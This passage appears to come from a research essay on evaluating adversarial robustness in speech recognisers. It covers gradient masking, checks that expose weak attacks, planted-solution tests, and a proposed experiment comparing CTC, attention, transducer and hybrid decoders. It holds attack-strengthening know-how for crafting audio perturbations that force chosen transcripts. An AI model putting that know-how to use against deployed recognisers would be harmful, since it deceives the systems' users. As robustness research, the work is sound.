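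Depth is the most likely cause of a shrinking gradient in an undefended recogniser. If each step of a recurrent layer multiplies the gradient by 0.9, only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, is left after 100 steps. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign can still work when the gradient is small everywhere, but it goes wrong if the useful part has shrunk much more than the rest.

Several checks can expose a weak attack:

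| Check | Sign of a weak attack |
|---|---|
| Run twice as many steps | the noise keeps getting quieter or the success rate keeps rising |
| Compare one large step with many small ones | the single step works better |
| Start from several random perturbations | some starts give much better results |
| Minimise a different loss | the new loss finds quieter noise |
| Attack without gradients | this succeeds where the gradient attack failed |
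| Raise or remove the loudness limit | success does not rise, or stays below 100% |

Random starts usually help modestly. Carlini and colleagues say they reduce distortion by up to about 10% (0.9 dB), and recommend using at least ten. Changing the loss can help far more. In one case that Pintor and colleagues re-examined, an image classifier's final probabilities were so extreme that the gradient became numerically useless. Computing the loss from the scores before they were converted to probabilities cut accuracy under attack from 95% to 1%.

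Gradient-free attacks need adapting for speech, because random changes will almost never produce a chosen sentence. One option is to start from a loud perturbation that already works and look for quieter ones that still produce the target. The boundary attack, which Carlini and colleagues recommend for image classifiers, works this way and needs only the model's final output, but it often takes over 100,000 queries. At a tenth of a second per transcription, 100,000 queries take almost three hours for each recording.

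The check without a loudness limit is especially informative for speech. If s is a recording of someone saying the target sentence, has the same length as the original x, and is transcribed correctly by the recogniser, then the perturbation d = s − x always works, because adding it to x gives s. When the two recordings are equally loud and unrelated, this perturbation has an SNR of −3 dB, so an attack never needs a louder one. An attack that fails even when perturbations this loud are allowed has therefore missed a solution that exists.

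Olivier and Raj's Carlini-Wagner attack started with a high limit on the size of the perturbation. If that limit was high enough for the perturbation to replace the speech, the 34 failures on the LSTM attention model show that the search was weak, not that those recordings were impossible to attack.

Plots of the loss can also show why an attack fails. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows a loss surface full of spikes and local minima around an image. Switching off the model's randomness made the surface much smoother, but a significant local minimum remained. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), the loss on the correct answer in an undefended image classifier rises quickly along the gradient and stays high.

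### Why passing the checks is not enough

A model can pass these checks and still have misleading gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied a defence that adds random noise inside an image classifier. The defence showed none of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list, and it raised accuracy under ordinary PGD from 65.44% to 70.26%. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step of the attack, accuracy fell to 62.70%, below the undefended model's.

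A stronger test plants a solution and checks whether the attack can find it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this for image classifiers:

1. Keep all the layers except the last one.
2. Take random points near the original image and others exactly at the perturbation limit.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. Every point at the limit is now an adversarial example for the new classifier.
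4. Run the original attack on it, and compare the result with the same number of random guesses.

If the attack fails, it was too weak to support any claim about the original model. The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test.

Researchers could adapt the test to speech by retraining only the final layer of each decoder, so that a known quiet perturbation produces the target transcript. The other layers have to stay unchanged because they may be what makes the gradient unreliable. If the attack finds the planted solution on the CTC model but misses it on the attention-based model, it is not searching both equally well, and researchers can't use its results to rank the models.

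### What changes along with the decoder

If two models differ in more than their decoders, a difference in robustness can't be attributed to the decoder, even when the attack is perfect. Bai and colleagues compared two image classifiers after adversarial training. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the Transformer classified 40.32% of images correctly and the convolutional network 32.26%. The networks also used different activation functions, the simple non-linear functions applied inside the layers. When the convolutional network was given the Transformer's activation function, its score rose to 40.27%, nearly equal to the Transformer's.

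In another attack, which pasted small textured patches onto the images, the Transformer kept 47.7% accuracy and the convolutional network 19.7%. But the Transformer had also been trained on images that were altered and mixed together. When the convolutional network was trained with two of the same methods, it reached 52.4%, higher than the Transformer.

Speech recognisers offer at least as many ways to go wrong:

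| What else changes | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|
| Encoder and front end | Use the same design for all decoders and, in one version of the experiment, the same parameters. |
| Depth | Test attention decoders with different numbers of layers, and a CTC output with extra layers. |
| Training data | Use the same recordings and the same artificial noise or speed changes, and repeat the training. |
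| Output units | Use one set of word pieces, so that each target has the same number of tokens. |
| Label smoothing | Train every model without it. |
| Accuracy on ordinary speech | Attack only recordings that all the models transcribe correctly. |

Equal accuracy is the most debatable item in the table. If a decoder makes a recogniser more accurate, and the higher accuracy makes it harder to attack, matching the accuracies removes a real effect of the decoder. Researchers should therefore report results for all recordings as well as for the matched ones.

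### A fair experiment

The comparison could start from the model in *Joint Beam Search Integrating CTC, Attention, and Transducer Decoders* (Sudo, Shakeel and colleagues, 2024), which has four decoders sharing one Conformer encoder with 83.3 million parameters. CTC adds 2.6 million parameters, the transducer 8.5 million and the attention decoder 30.3 million. The fourth decoder, Mask-CTC, fills in uncertain parts of a CTC transcript. On the cleaner LibriSpeech test set, the word error rates were 2.8% for CTC, 2.6% for the transducer and 2.7% for attention, so these three are almost equally accurate without an attack. Sudo and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks.

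A hybrid output would replace Mask-CTC in this comparison. The encoder produces one vector every 40 milliseconds, so with three hidden Markov model states per speech sound, each sound would take at least 120 milliseconds. The twelve sounds of "winter is coming" would take at least 1.44 seconds, longer than many people need to say them. Using one state per sound would avoid this problem.

The experiment could then proceed as follows:

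1. **Train the models.** Train five joint models, each with all four decoders on a shared encoder, and five separate models for each decoder. That makes 25 models.
2. **Choose recordings and targets.** Pair 100 recordings with target sentences of similar length, and use the same pairs for every model. Include both fluent and unnatural targets, and check that every model transcribes a spoken version of each target correctly.
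3. **Tune the attacks.** Use 20 other recordings to choose the loss, step size and number of steps for each decoder, with the same number of trials for each.
4. **Exchange the results.** Use the perturbations found for one decoder as starting points for attacks on the others.
5. **Measure the noise.** For each recording, keep the quietest perturbation from any attack that makes the complete recogniser output the exact target.

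In a joint model, all four decoders receive the same vectors from the encoder, so any difference in robustness between them must arise after the encoder. But training with four losses may produce an unusual encoder. Comparing separate models also includes the effect of each decoder's loss on its encoder, which comes with the choice of architecture in practice.

Starting an attack on one architecture from a perturbation made for another is a direct test for gradient masking. Suppose attacks on an attention-based recogniser usually end at 25 dB, but reach 35 dB when they start from a perturbation made for CTC on the same encoder. This would show that the usual attacks had missed a quieter solution.

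The hybrid output always uses a language model, so the other three should be tested both without one and with the same one.

There would be 100 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 4,000 main attacks. At five minutes each, they would take about 330 hours on one graphics card. Using ten random starts for each attack would take about 3,300 hours, so it would be sensible to do this only for a subset. Training the models would take additional time.

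For each decoder, a curve shows the share of recordings attacked successfully at each SNR. The curves of two decoders can cross. If attacks on decoder A succeed on 80% of recordings at 30 dB and 90% at 20 dB, while attacks on decoder B succeed on 60% and 99%, A is easier to attack with quiet noise and harder to attack with loud noise. In that case, the decoders can be ranked only at a given noise level.

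### Results for and against an effect of architecture

The researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, for example 3 dB, which makes the noise's amplitude about 1.4 times as large. The evidence would then favour an effect of architecture if one decoder needed noise at least 3 dB louder across the training runs, in both the joint and the separate models. The difference would also have to persist under longer attacks, with exchanged starting points and in the planted-solution test. Repeating the comparison with a different encoder, such as an LSTM, would show whether the effect extends beyond the Conformer.

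The claim that one architecture is harder to attack than another would be weaker if the difference between them shrank every time the attack improved, or reversed from one training run or encoder to the next.

Failing to find a difference would not rule one out. With five training runs and an interval of ±2.9 dB, an observed difference of 0.5 dB would be compatible with a true difference as large as 3.4 dB. With ten runs, the interval would extend from −1.4 to 2.4 dB, so the researchers could conclude that any difference is smaller than 3 dB. The joint models may need fewer runs, because comparing decoders on the same encoder removes the variation between encoders.

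Either result would hold only for the kind of perturbation tested, since the ranking of CTC and attention reversed when one fixed noise had to work on every recording. If attacks failed to transfer between the models, that would not support either conclusion, because two equally vulnerable models can have different weaknesses.

Changing the size of the decoders could also show why one architecture is harder to attack than another. If an attention-based recogniser is harder to attack only when its decoder has many layers, depth is the likely cause, and a better optimiser might remove the advantage. If it is just as hard to attack with a one-layer decoder, its dependence on earlier tokens becomes a more plausible explanation. A similar test for the transducer would replace the prediction network with a lookup table over the last token or two and measure whether the noise needed for an attack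 moves closer to the amount needed for CTC.
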